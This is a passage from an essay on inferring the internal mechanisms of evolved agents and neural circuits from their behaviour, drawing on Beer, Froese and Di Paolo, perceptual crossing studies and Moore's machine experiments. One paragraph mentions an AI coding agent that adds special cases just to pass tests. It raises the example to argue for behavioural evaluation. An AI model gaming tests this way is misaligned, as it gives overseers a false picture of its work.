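The curves rose and fell several times. If the agent had decided at a particular moment, a switch would have changed the outcome before that moment and made no difference after it. With circles, the agent was uncommitted while it first centred itself and largely committed during its first sweep. During later sweeps it was uncommitted again, except at the turning points. It became largely committed for good only at the last turning point, near time 38. With diamonds, it was fairly committed to avoidance by time 27 but wavered again during the final sweep.

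Beer concludes that the agent repeatedly makes and undoes its choice, and that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the movement that expresses it. An experimenter who tried only one or two switch times could easily have reported a definite moment of decision. The test has a weakness, because a switch leaves the agent facing a diamond in a state that a circle produced, which never happens in an ordinary trial. The curves therefore measure how easily a change of object can disrupt the response, which may differ from how settled the response is when nothing changes.

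### Varying the history

A network with feedback retains traces of earlier input, so tests that always begin the same way may miss some of an agent's behaviour.

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and many earlier studies had linked this bonding to the hormone oxytocin. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) describes a study of voles that lacked the oxytocin receptor. In the standard test, which offers an animal the choice between its partner and a stranger, voles that had lived with their partners for five days preferred them about as much as normal voles did. When the same laboratory ran the same test after only six hours together, normal voles already preferred their partners, but voles without the receptor did not.

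An agent's history can also leave it with an ability that ordinary tests do not reveal. In an experiment that Froemke recounts, four adults wore moulds in their outer ears for six weeks. At first they could hardly judge the height of a sound source, but they gradually relearned how. When they took the moulds out, they could locate sounds normally at once, so the new skill had not overwritten the old one. Testing them without the moulds before and after the six weeks would not have shown that they had learned anything.

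### What the dynamics added

Beer then examined the network itself, calculating for each position of the object the velocity at which the agent would settle if the object stayed there. At most positions early in the fall, this velocity carries the agent towards the object, but the neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots and turns back, producing the sweeps. Near the centre line there is also a region where the velocity settles to zero, and the agent catches an object if it comes to rest while the object is in this region. Wider objects shift the region so that the agent meets it earlier in its series of sweeps. It catches a normal circle at the fourth crossing of the centre line, and the near-diamonds of the odd peak at the third. Beer therefore predicted that still wider objects would produce two more peaks, at the second crossing and the first, and he found them at widths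 of about 48 to 54 and from about 59 upwards. He also correctly predicted that cutting one connection between two interneurons, just as the last sweep reached the region, would make the agent miss circles. The analysis also explained the agent's errors. In two successful trials and two failures, the object passed through a region where the agent would eventually have stopped, but the agent stopped in only two of these trials because its network was in a different state each time.

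Extending the width curve to 100 units would have revealed the extra peaks without analysing the network. But nothing in the curve suggested testing widths that large, and each peak would have looked like a separate oddity, when all of them come from the same process as an ordinary catch. Beer also found no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented width, which undermines the inference that the agent represents width because it responds to width in the tests.

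### The observer's distinctions and the agent's

Someone who has seen Beer's curves may well say that the agent "can tell circles from diamonds". Gaul and Izquierdo argue in *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science* that such descriptions conflate a claim about the conditions of observation (what an observer must see to apply the description) with a claim about cognitive distinctions (the differences the agent itself responds to).

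*Describing versus Explaining the Behaviour of Evolved and Learned Agents* gives the example of a friend who goes into a closed room to fetch a red pen from a desk holding red and green pens. The friend returns with a red pen, and does equally well when asked for a green one. An observer might conclude that the friend can tell red from green. But the friend could be colour-blind and have read labels on the pens, or used an instrument that measures colour. Seeing a colour, reading a word and reading a number are different abilities, but the observer sees the right pen in each case. Removing the labels would show whether the friend had relied on them.

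Williams, Beer and Gasser (2008), in *Evolving Referential Communication in Embodied Dynamical Agents*, evolved a sender that had to get a receiver to a target when the receiver had no information about the target's location. Gaul and Izquierdo report that if nothing restricted the agents' movements, the sender shepherded the receiver to the target, or sat on the target until the receiver bumped into it and stopped. The receiver reached the target, but few people would call this communication.

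Williams, Beer and Gasser proposed stricter criteria. The encounter must constrain what the receiver does later, the receiver's behaviour must vary with the thing the communication is about, and the encounter must be at some remove from that thing. Shepherding fails the last criterion. Gaul and Izquierdo accept such criteria for designing tasks, but point out that they are still conditions of observation, and that an agent can satisfy them without having the ability the observer has in mind.

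Their own simulation shows how this can happen. Two agents, a sender and a receiver, live on a ring and have identical networks except for swapped motor connections. The sender first passes a target, either a single post or a pair. The target then disappears and the sender meets the receiver. The sender then disappears too, and the receiver has to choose between a single post on one side and a pair on the other. Only 16 of 176 evolutionary searches produced agents that could do this reliably.

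In the two agents that Gaul and Izquierdo analysed, the sender keeps its speed after passing a single post, and the agents cross three times. After passing a pair of posts, the sender slows almost to a stop. Contacts push the receiver's network in steps towards a threshold, beyond which the receiver turns round and slows down. After three crossings, the network is so close to the threshold that either a single post or a pair will push it over, even though it seems natural to say that the sender tells the receiver what to look for and that the receiver then recognises it.

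At that point the receiver cannot distinguish the target from the alternative, yet it still succeeds. If it meets the single post first, it turns and stays nearby. If it meets the pair first, it turns and runs into the posts again, and these contacts reset its network and send it towards the target. The receiver needs several contacts to tell the right posts from the wrong ones, and it depends on how the posts are laid out.

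Gaul and Izquierdo therefore attribute a distinction to an agent in a particular state, rather than to the agent as a whole. The agent distinguishes two stimuli in that state if they lead it to behave in sufficiently different ways. They draw the results as a graph whose points are patterns of behaviour and whose arrows are the stimuli that lead from one to another. In the state farthest from the threshold, a single post, a fast partner and a slow partner all have the same effect, so the agent cannot tell another agent from a post. This complicates the claim that the two agents communicate. Gaul and Izquierdo do not think there is a fact of the matter about whether they do, and ask only whether calling it communication helps investigators understand how the agents work.

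Gaul and Izquierdo also acknowledge several limits to their method. The graph divides a continuous process into five patterns of behaviour and four kinds of contact. This worked because the contacts were clearly separate and the agents mostly settled down between them, but a response that varied smoothly with the stimulus would not fit. The graph includes only transitions that occurred during the task, and a complete one would have to cover every possible stimulus in every possible state. The graph alone does not show how the agent moves; the same graph might describe a driver who brakes after speed bumps. The observer also decides how much two responses must differ to count as distinct. Gaul and Izquierdo call this choice "ultimately arbitrary" and reject the idea that an agent's evolutionary history could settle it.

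A practical difficulty is that drawing the graph required knowing the network's internal states. An investigator who cannot observe them could instead group the agent's histories, treating two as equivalent if the agent then responds in the same way to every later stimulus. But this method can only cover the stimuli that someone has tried.

### The case for starting with behaviour

Neuroscientists can record from particular cells and switch them off, but many treat behaviour as an afterthought. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that behavioural work should usually come first, because a neuroscientist who does not know which operations a behaviour involves cannot know what to look for in the brain. Biologists have mapped every cell and connection in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for instance, but still only partly understand how the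 worm's behaviour arises.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts and use cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. Which cell responds would indicate the direction of the sound. Researchers later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have understood the circuit without Jeffress's proposal.

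Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and a different circuit. Krakauer and colleagues use this to warn against inferring general principles from a single circuit. It is an equally good reason not to infer a circuit from behaviour. Analysis of the task suggested a procedure that would work, but researchers had to study each animal's brain to find out whether the animal used it.

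Krakauer and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor as it started up three video games. They disabled transistors, measured what each one responded to and looked for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. None of these methods came close to recovering the chip's basic design, which engineers already knew. Krakauer and colleagues blame the lack of any hypothesis about behaviour, since the "behaviour" consisted of ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. They suggest starting with what the chip has to do during a game, such as tracking positions on the screen and responding to the joystick. It is plausible that this would have worked better, but the experiment did not test it.

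Investigators who start with behaviour have to decide which behaviour to study. Krakauer and colleagues favour studying what an animal does to survive in its native habitat. Research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in their own electric field, shows why. For years, researchers applied distortions to the whole fish at once, but fish treat such distortions as signals from other fish. When researchers distorted only a small part of the field, as prey does, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed.

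Froemke replies that adaptable species such as humans and mice may have no native habitat, and that it is more important to find out what an animal can do under unexpected conditions. Beer's results support him. An evolved agent's native habitat, if it has one, is the set of evaluation trials, and this agent made almost no errors there. The odd peak among the hybrids, which was an important clue to how the agent works, appeared only with shapes the agent had never encountered.

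Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, extend the same argument to AI agents built on language models, which use websites and software on a person's behalf. Developers mostly evaluate these agents by whether they complete the task. Cherep, Singh and Maes object that agents with the same score may work in very different ways. One coding agent might fix a bug properly while another adds special cases just to pass the tests. They cite a study of simulated walking in which simple oscillators, which ignore the sensors, competed well with trained networks on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks got much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

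Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test formally. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be two policies, the rules by which two agents choose their actions. Suppose both get the same score $M$ but differ in a property $q$ that matters, such as robustness. The score then fails to identify the property. A behavioural test is a measure $B$, taken from the agents' recorded actions, for which

$$q(\pi_A) \neq q(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_A) \neq B(\pi_B)$$

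This requirement is demanding because every difference in the property must show up in the agents' actions under some test condition. Differences in robustness to noise show up once someone adds noise. But agents can differ in their decision-making strategy, which Cherep and colleagues also list as a possible property, without acting differently, just as Braitenberg's vehicle can be rewired without changing its movements.

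Cherep and colleagues expect behavioural tests to complement interpretability research, with tests finding patterns and interpretability research working out how a network produces them. They call for automatic methods of inferring strategies from sequences of actions, environments that experimenters can alter one factor at a time, and ways of studying agents that adapt to one another. As an example of such an environment, they describe a system that alters web pages before a shopping agent receives them. Researchers used it to change prices, ratings and persuasive cues separately, and found that leading agents were far more sensitive to all three than people were.

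### When a description is enough

A person can choose a shopping agent by knowing that high ratings influence it, how strongly, and whether a rival agent is less susceptible, without knowing why. Description is also enough for most decisions about whether to use an agent under conditions that someone has already tested. It can reveal faults, such as the bands of starting positions from which Beer's agent misses circles. Often it is enough to correct them too. If those positions were added to the evaluation trials, selection would then favour agents that catch circles from them. Description can also refute a proposed mechanism that predicts the wrong behaviour, even when it cannot establish the right one.

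Description is less reliable for predictions outside the tested range. Someone who knew only the curve for widths between 30 and 42 would expect the agent to avoid an object 50 units wide, but the agent often catches objects of that width. Description is also not enough for repairing or removing a particular part, or for claiming that two agents work in the same way. In Froemke's example, the standard test could show that voles without the oxytocin receptor still preferred their partners after five days together, but not that they formed the bond in the same way as normal voles.

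## A worked case of inferring a circuit from behaviour

In a study published online in 2009, Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to infer an evolved agent's circuit from its behaviour, then checked their answer against the agent's network. They wanted to know why, in the perceptual crossing task, the agent left its fixed object but stayed with its partner. Two simple tests suggested that the agent timed its contacts, but the network contained no timer.

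### The agent

Froese and Di Paolo built on a model from Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka's *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction* (2007). The first agents in that model stopped at whatever they touched. This works if the agents meet each other first, but an agent that reaches its fixed object first stays there. Agents that moved back and forth over an object, as people often do, evolved only after Di Paolo and colleagues added a delay between a touch and its signal reaching the network. Agents soon evolved that could tell the partner from its shadow, but agents that could tell the partner from the fixed object were harder to evolve.

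Froese and Di Paolo tried hard to evolve good agents without a delay but failed, and settled on a delay of 25 time units. The resulting agents depended on the delay and could no longer distinguish the fixed object from the partner when the delay fell below 20 units.

Froese and Di Paolo began with networks of 11 neurons and found reliable controllers with as few as four. They chose the best controller from the most successful of ten evolutionary runs, removed connections by hand until it needed only three neurons, and evolved the pruned network for another 800 generations. One neuron drives the agent to its right, another drives it to its left, and the third affects its movement only through the other two.

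They then tested a pair of these agents from every combination of starting positions, for 1,600 time units each. The scores averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. This score counts the time the agents spend looking for each other, so a pair that starts far apart loses points even if it behaves perfectly. Merritt and colleagues required a score of 0.99, but their score ignores the first 400 time units, so the two are not comparable.

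### Two tests of contact time

Froese and Di Paolo examined one typical trial closely, in which the agents started at positions 100 and 500. Each agent first ran into its own fixed object, passed back and forth over it, and moved on after the third contact. The agents then met and kept crossing each other until the end of the trial.

The third contact with the fixed object lasted 116 time steps (ten steps make one time unit) and the third contact with the partner lasted 56, close to the expected ratio of two to one. The earlier model had shown that agents could use this difference in duration, so Froese and Di Paolo tested whether theirs did.

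Froese and Di Paolo reran the trial and shrank the fixed objects from 4 units to 3 just before the third contact. The contact now lasted 101 steps, and the agents never left their fixed objects, which were on opposite sides of the ring, so they scored only 0.06. In another rerun, Froese and Di Paolo enlarged the agents from 4 units to 10 just before the agents' third contact with each other. That contact lasted 108 steps, and the agents drifted apart, scoring 0.59.

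These are good tests by the standards of the previous section. Each changes one feature of the stimulus at a chosen moment. Shortening the contact makes the agent stay with a fixed object it would usually leave, and lengthening it makes the agent leave a partner it would usually stay with. The obvious conclusion is that the agent leaves if the third contact lasts longer than about 105 steps.

The tests have a small flaw. Changing an object's size also changes when the contact starts, because the agent reaches the edge of a large object sooner and the edge of a small one later. Froese and Di Paolo therefore changed both the length of the third contact and the time since the second. This might matter if the second contact still affected the agent, but not if the agent only timed each contact.

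### The proposed circuit

Froese and Di Paolo then drew a circuit that would behave in this way. An integrator adds up how long the touch signal has been on during the last $K$ units of time. A threshold unit switches on when this total, $C$, lies between a lower limit $T_1$ and an upper limit $T_2$, and while it is on it pushes the agent to the left. A separate connection pushes the agent to the right whenever there is no touch signal. If $I$ is the delayed touch signal, either 0 or 1, their diagram amounts to

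$$v = G_2\,(1 - I) - G_1\,[\,T_1 < C < T_2\,]$$

where $v$ is the agent's velocity to the right, the square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ set the strength of the two pushes.

Without any contact, this agent moves steadily to the right. A contact of moderate length switches on the threshold unit and sends the agent back to the object. After a longer contact, the total exceeds $T_2$, the threshold unit switches off and the agent moves on. The two tests place $T_2$ between 101 and 108 steps.

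The agent turns back to the partner's shadow as it would to the partner, but the shadow keeps moving away, so the circuit does not need to recognise it.

### The trial that refuted it

The circuit still lacked a value for $T_1$. To find one, Froese and Di Paolo examined a trial that had gone badly, in which the agents started at 557 and 32. The agents met almost at once, separated after about 2,000 steps, and settled together only after step 10,000. Froese and Di Paolo expected to find that an unusually long contact had driven them apart.

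The contact before the separation was the fourth rather than the third, and it lasted only 64 steps. When Froese and Di Paolo reduced both agents to 3 units just before this contact, it lasted 55 steps, and the agents stayed together for an almost perfect score. Duration clearly still mattered, but the dividing line had moved:

| Starting positions | Object touched | Contact | Duration (steps) | What the agent did next |
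|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 500 | Fixed object | Third | 116 | Left |
| 100 and 500 | Fixed object, shrunk | Third | 101 | Stayed |
| 100 and 500 | Partner | Third | 56 | Stayed |
| 100 and 500 | Partner, enlarged | Third | 108 | Left |
| 557 and 32 | Partner | Fourth | 64 | Left |
| 557 and 32 | Partner, shrunk | Fourth | 55 | Stayed |

No single cut-off fits all six results, because an agent stayed after a 101-step contact and left after a 64-step contact. Froese and Di Paolo rejected the circuit at this point, before analysing the network.

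Froese and Di Paolo were lucky to find this trial. After the pruning, pairs separated with no object nearby to disturb them, but only from a narrow band of starting positions. Pairs with the original four-neuron controller never did. If Froese and Di Paolo had studied that better agent, the timer explanation might have passed all their tests.

### What the network does

To analyse the network, Froese and Di Paolo disconnected it from the ring and held its input constant. For each of the two possible inputs, they started it from 50 different states and let it run for 8,000 steps. It always settled into the same state for a given input, so each input has one attractor. With the sensor off, the right motor neuron is almost fully on (0.91) and the left almost fully off (0.04), so the agent moves right at a speed of 0.87. With the sensor on, the right neuron's output is 0.02 and the left's is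 0.98, so the agent moves left at 0.96.

Contacts are too short for the network to settle into an attractor, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the network moves between attractors. The attractors alone would suggest an agent that moves right until it touches something and then moves left. Some parts of the transitions between them are much faster than others. When a touch signal arrives, the left motor neuron switches on almost immediately, while the right one declines slowly. When the signal ends, the left motor neuron may stay on for some time. It switches off quickly only once the right motor neuron's output has fallen somewhere below 0.5. The right motor neuron then recovers slowly.

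The network therefore takes one route when a touch signal begins and another when it ends, a property called hysteresis. As a result, the right motor neuron's output depends partly on earlier contacts.

When an agent arrives at its fixed object moving right, the signal from the first contact switches on the left motor neuron while the right one is still almost fully on. The two nearly cancel out, so the agent turns round but moves back slowly, which makes the second contact longer. During this contact the right motor neuron declines further, until the left one switches off. The agent then turns right again, slowly at first because the right motor neuron has not recovered, and makes its third contact.

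The signal from this contact switches the left motor neuron back on, but the right one starts from a lower level than it did the first time. If the contact is long, the output of the right motor neuron soon falls far enough for the left one to switch off again, and the agent moves away to the right without another contact. If the contact is short, as it is when the partner is moving the other way, the left motor neuron stays on longer. This brings the agent back for another contact, and the cycle continues.

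The agent needs three contacts before it can leave because the earlier ones bring the network into a state from which a long contact can release it. Nothing in the network counts contacts or compares their duration with a fixed limit. The dividing line can move because the effect of a contact depends on how far the right motor neuron has already fallen. Froese and Di Paolo traced these states only in the trial that started at 100 and 500. They did not show directly that earlier contacts had left the right motor neuron unusually low before the 64-step contact in the other trial, but this is a reasonable inference.

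### How far the warning reaches

Froese and Di Paolo concluded that researchers should be wary of inferring hidden mechanisms from behaviour. They argued that if a plausible inference fails for a circuit of three neurons, similar inferences about people are risky. They were particularly concerned about researchers who describe a behaviour with a diagram and then treat its boxes as parts of the agent.

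Their study supports the second point better than the first. The 64-step contact was a behavioural observation that anyone could have made without access to the network, so behaviour was enough to refute the circuit. But the circuit was based on only two altered contacts in a single trial, and it was about the simplest one that would fit. We can therefore learn little from its failure about what a longer series of tests could have achieved.

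The next step could have been a model with some memory. Suppose that each contact leaves a trace which fades with time, and that the agent leaves when the trace passes a limit:

$$m_n = d_n + m_{n-1}\,e^{-g_n/T}, \qquad \text{leave if } m_n > \theta$$

Here $d_n$ is the duration of the $n$th contact, $g_n$ is the time since the previous one, $T$ sets how slowly the trace fades, and $\theta$ is the limit. This model can fit all six results in the table. An agent stayed after 101 steps at its fixed object and left after 116, whereas in the other trial the agents stayed after 55 steps and left after 64. The limit $\theta$ can be the same in both cases if the trace from earlier contacts was between 37 and 61 steps greater in the second. That is plausible because the agents had already made three contacts in the second case, compared with two in the first.

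Fitting six results with two adjustable numbers proves little, but the model makes testable predictions. For example, it predicts that the same final contact will make the agent leave after two long contacts but not after two short ones. Froese and Di Paolo could have tested this by changing the object's size before the first or second contact instead of the third.

This model would also have been closer to the truth than the original circuit. In the real network, a quantity builds up during each contact, carries over to the next, and triggers a switch once it has built up enough. The idea of an integrator and a threshold was therefore partly right. The main mistakes were treating each contact separately and imagining the integrator and the threshold as separate parts.

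Behaviour alone would not have corrected the second mistake. In the network, the trace is the output of the right motor neuron, which also drives the agent, so almost any change to that neuron would affect both the timer and how fast the agent moves when it is touching nothing. In Froese and Di Paolo's diagram, an engineer could adjust the timer without affecting that speed. A behavioural model with memory could correctly predict when the agent leaves but still be wrong about the effect of altering a part.

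Froese and Di Paolo also argued that the agents' behaviour emerges largely from their interaction. Most of their evidence comes from other experiments, in which they swapped the two agents' sensory inputs and evolved agents to seek the partner's shadow. The network analysis supports a more limited claim. The partner's movement helps determine how long each contact lasts, and therefore which way the network goes, but the slow decline and sudden switch are properties of the agent's own network.

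### What one agent could not show

This agent is a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a timer to be sensitive to the duration of contacts. A single example cannot establish how common such agents are, or which of this agent's features the task requires.

The sensory delay, for example, was essential to Froese and Di Paolo's agent, and it seemed essential to the task as well because they failed to evolve good agents without it. Di Paolo and colleagues had already suggested that delays might help explain why people move back and forth over objects, and had predicted that people with longer delays would make wider movements.

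In 2022, Eduardo Izquierdo, Gabriel Severino and Haily Merritt showed that the delay is unnecessary. According to Merritt and colleagues, the three researchers left the initial search out of the score and tested every candidate from the same evenly spread starting positions. Without a delay, some successful pairs crossed each other only a few times, while others crossed perpetually. To get more pairs that kept crossing, the researchers added a reward for the number of crossings.

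Sangati and Fukushima (2023), in *PCE simulation toolkit*, reached the same conclusion with their own program, which they published so that others could check and extend the results. They also cite a 2015 experiment which suggests that a sensory delay does not help people coordinate. The earlier failures to evolve agents without a delay were therefore due to the searches rather than the task, and a failed evolutionary search is in general only weak evidence that no solution exists.

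Merritt and colleagues add that the earlier studies reported only perpetual crossers, and that most of those studies described a single solution. Nobody could tell from them whether the other strategy was rare or had evolved and gone unreported.

Sangati and Fukushima found more variety when they let the two agents have different controllers. With identical controllers, none of their runs with one or two neurons produced a robust solution, and only 2 of 40 runs with three neurons did. When they evolved the two partners in separate populations, all 40 runs succeeded, even those with a single neuron per agent. In a typical pair, one agent moves slowly and speeds up when it touches anything, while the other moves fast and slows down on contact. Both travel the same way round the ring, and they adjust to nearly the same speed when they meet. These pairs need much simpler networks than Froese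 and Di Paolo's because each agent can rely on its partner to behave differently.

Identical controllers do not always do the same thing. In one of Sangati and Fukushima's four-neuron pairs, the agents crossed several times and then moved off together. From then on, the states of their two networks followed completely different paths. Someone who recorded only one agent would have missed half of what the controller was doing.

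### Twenty-six circuits

Merritt and colleagues wanted to study a collection of agents instead of one, so they ran 100 searches each for networks of two, three and four neurons. Some of the agents succeeded for the wrong reasons, and the researchers had to deal with these before they could trust the results.

In preliminary work, many successful agents had relied on the fixed object or the shadow. For instance, an agent might touch its partner's shadow first, which would put its network into a state that made it stay with whatever it touched next, usually the partner. Such pairs score highly and appear to recognise each other, but their success depends on the layout of the ring. Merritt and colleagues therefore tested every candidate with all the objects present, without the fixed objects, and without the shadows.

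Of the 300 searches, 34 produced controllers that scored above 0.99. Merritt and colleagues then tested all 300 final controllers from 36,000 starting positions instead of 78, with trials twice as long and a finer time step. Only 26 passed, of which 3 had two neurons, 10 had three and 13 had four. These 26 also succeeded when the researchers moved the fixed objects or changed the distance between the partner and its shadow.

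Both strategies appeared among the 26. The three two-neuron circuits and seven of the ten three-neuron circuits stopped crossing after a few passes, and the other three-neuron circuits were perpetual crossers.

Merritt and colleagues chose a three-neuron perpetual crosser to analyse in detail. It behaved much like Froese and Di Paolo's agent, although it had no sensory delay. In the trial they describe, it turned back to its fixed object three times before moving on, and left the shadow sooner.

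Its network had a different set of attractors, however. Froese and Di Paolo's had one with the sensor off and one with it on. This network also had one with the sensor off, but it had two with the sensor fully on, although the agent only ever approached one of those two. Merritt and colleagues used a sensor that turns on gradually, so they could also study the network with the sensor partly on. It then had a limit cycle, a loop of states that it would repeat indefinitely if the input stayed the same.

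When Merritt and colleagues followed the network's states during actual encounters, they found that the limit cycle played no crucial part in the perpetual crossing. The sensor value changes too much during an encounter for the network to settle into the cycle. The crossing continues because each touch reverses the agent's direction, which ends the touch, and the agent then turns back and touches its partner again. Since the oscillation in the network seems to match the one in the behaviour, someone looking inside the network could have wrongly concluded that the limit cycle produces the crossing. Froese and Di Paolo had also reached the wrong mechanism, in their case by looking at behaviour.

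The full set of circuits supports this conclusion, though less strongly than the statistics might suggest. Half of the perpetual crossers had limit cycles, compared with 22 per cent of the circuits that stopped crossing. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 26 circuits, the test could easily have missed a real association. The other half of the perpetual crossers had no limit cycle, which is more informative because it shows that perpetual crossing does not require one.

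Merritt and colleagues also paired agents with partners that had different controllers. The average score was 0.78 for three-neuron circuits and 0.84 for four-neuron circuits, where chance is 0.5. Most pairs either did well or failed. One pair of three-neuron agents scored a perfect 1 in one arrangement but only 0.67 when the agents swapped sides. Neither the agents' strategies nor the presence of limit cycles predicted which pairs would succeed. According to the abstract of the published article, the similarity of the two controllers did not predict success either. A controller that works perfectly with a copy of itself may therefore depend on features of that copy.

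Merritt and colleagues also used their unresponsive decoy to test another simple rule, that the agent stays with anything that moves back and forth as its partner does. The agent kept crossing the decoy at many combinations of swing rate and distance, so it does not strictly require a responsive partner. But these combinations did not include the agent's own typical rate and distance, which its identical partner would share. This counts against the idea that the network is simply tuned to its partner's usual movement. The researchers tested only one agent this way and leave open whether others would respond similarly.

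### A mechanism shared by 111 circuits

*Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms* (Severino, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of what successful agents have in common. It analysed 111 circuits that had passed extensive tests. The circuits performed equally well but used four distinct strategies. Individual agents switched between these strategies depending on their recent history and on what their partner was doing. A researcher who watched an agent with one partner could therefore give an accurate description of its strategy that would not hold with another partner.

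Severino and colleagues also found that the agents' sensitivity to a responsive partner depended on how several features of the feedback they received were scaled relative to one another, not on any single feature. This fits the failure of Froese and Di Paolo's circuit, which was meant to explain everything by the duration of one contact.

Severino and colleagues identified one two-part mechanism behind the four strategies, present in all 111 circuits. The contingency cue is a pattern over time in the sensor's activity that occurs with a responsive partner but not with other objects. Conditional stability means the network is organised so that an interaction lasts only if this pattern is present. The agents would not stay together if the cue had no effect on the network's stability, and an agent would remain stuck at its fixed object if its network settled into a stable interaction with anything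 the agent touched.

An agent from a related study shows how these two parts might work in practice. For *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions* (2025), Severino, Winkler and Barwich ran 1,000 searches with three-neuron networks. Of the resulting controllers, 183 scored above 0.99, and 111 still did after stricter testing. The researchers then followed one agent's network through encounters with each kind of object.

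When nothing touches the sensor, this agent moves right at a moderate speed. When the sensor is on, its possible states divide into two regions, one leading to movement in each direction. What happens next depends on the object:

- The shadow passes quickly, so the touch ends before the network has moved far. The agent returns to its original state and carries on.
- The partner turns back too, so the agents touch repeatedly. The repeated touches last long enough to carry the network into a region where the third neuron is more active. There the oscillation dies down and the network settles, and the agent drifts along with its partner.
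- The fixed object also causes repeated touches, and these carry the network into the same region. But the object does not move with the agent, so the network cannot settle. The oscillations grow slower and wider until the agent passes beyond the object and loses contact.

In this agent, the cue would be a series of touches that continues and changes as the partner responds. The interaction is conditionally stable because the network can settle only when it receives such a series. Froese and Di Paolo's agent fits the same general description, but its cue is a short contact after earlier ones, and a long contact at that point breaks the cycle.

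Severino and colleagues tested their account of this agent by changing the speed at which its partner ran, which altered both the partner's movements and its network. On average, the agent and others with a similar mechanism tolerated partners up to about ten times faster or slower than normal. Beyond that, pairs failed because the slower agent responded too late. Without timely feedback, the faster agent's network followed almost the same path as with a fixed object. The slower agent's network followed the same path as with a shadow, because the faster agent had gone before it could react. The networks' states therefore showed what kind of mistake each agent was making, which the score alone would not have shown.

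The shared mechanism identifies what the successful circuits have in common, which 111 separate wiring diagrams would not. But this two-part description comes close to restating the task, because any agent that stays with a responsive partner and leaves everything else must respond to some difference between them, and must stay only when that difference is present. Most of the explanation lies in how a particular network meets these requirements. Examples are the slow decline of a motor neuron in Froese and Di Paolo's agent and the region where the third neuron is more active in the 2025 agent.

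Severino and colleagues describe the combination of cue and conditional stability as necessary, but their evidence comes from circuits evolved for one task. The single-neuron pairs that Sangati and Fukushima evolved would be a good test of this claim. In these pairs, one agent speeds up on contact and the other slows down. Each agent responds in the same way to anything it touches, so if the pairs have a contingency cue, it would have to depend on how the two agents' different responses combine.

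## Working out which mechanisms the behaviour leaves open

A single badly timed contact refuted Froese and Di Paolo's timer circuit. Some wrong mechanisms can't be refuted this way, because they would produce exactly the same behaviour as the right one. Anyone planning more tests therefore needs to consider identifiability, which is whether a given kind of evidence could single out one of the candidate mechanisms.

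### Two machines with the same outputs

Two machines each receive a 0 or a 1 at every step and output a 0 or a 1. Machine A stores the last input and outputs 1 when the new input differs from it. Machine B tracks parity, which is 1 if the machine has received an odd number of 1s so far and 0 if even. It stores the parity from the last two steps and outputs 1 when the new parity differs from the parity two steps earlier. All stored values start at 0.

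| Step | Input | A's store afterwards | B's latest parity | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Parity flips whenever a 1 arrives, so it changes over two steps only if exactly one of the two inputs was a 1, meaning the inputs differed. The outputs therefore agree on every sequence, however long, and no input-output test can separate the machines. But after the inputs 1, 0, 0, machine A's store holds 0 while both of machine B's stores hold 1, so reading a single stored bit at that point tells them apart.

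The difference matters when predicting what a fault will do. If A's store jams at 0, the machine repeats its input. If the store for B's older parity jams at 0, the machine outputs the parity of the whole sequence, which no jam in A's store could cause.

### Moore's experiments on machines

Edward Moore worked out the general theory in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states, and its state and input determine what it does next. Moore's experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine.

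Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beforehand. For any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently in some other experiment. Such a machine is easy to build by adding a counter to the original. It could copy the original for the first million inputs and then output only 0s, and any shorter experiment would miss the change.

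He also showed that an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a University of Auckland page, states the theorem, there is a machine whose states can all be told apart in pairs, yet no experiment can determine which state it started in. The following four-state machine has this property:

| State | Output in this state | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
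|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. If the experimenter's first input is 0, the machine goes to state 4, as it would have done from state 3. If the first input is 1, it goes to state 3, as it would have done from state 2. Either way, the experimenter can no longer rule out one of the other starting states. The Auckland page compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the obstacle disappears if the experimenter can restart the machine or has several copies in the same state. Simulated agents, unlike animals and people, can be restarted exactly.

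An experimenter who knows an upper limit on the number of states can learn much more about the mechanism. Suppose a machine has $n$ states, and we group together the states that respond alike to every input sequence of length one, then of length two, and so on. If an increase in length splits no group, no later increase will. There can be at most $n$ groups, so any two states that behave differently do so within $n-1$ inputs.

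The same reasoning applies to two machines if we treat their states as one collection. Machine A has two states and machine B has four, the possible combinations of its two stored bits. Any difference between them must appear within five inputs, so their agreement on all 32 sequences of that length proves that they always agree. For two machines with up to ten states each, the experimenter has to check all 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs. With up to twenty states each, there are about 550 billion sequences to check.

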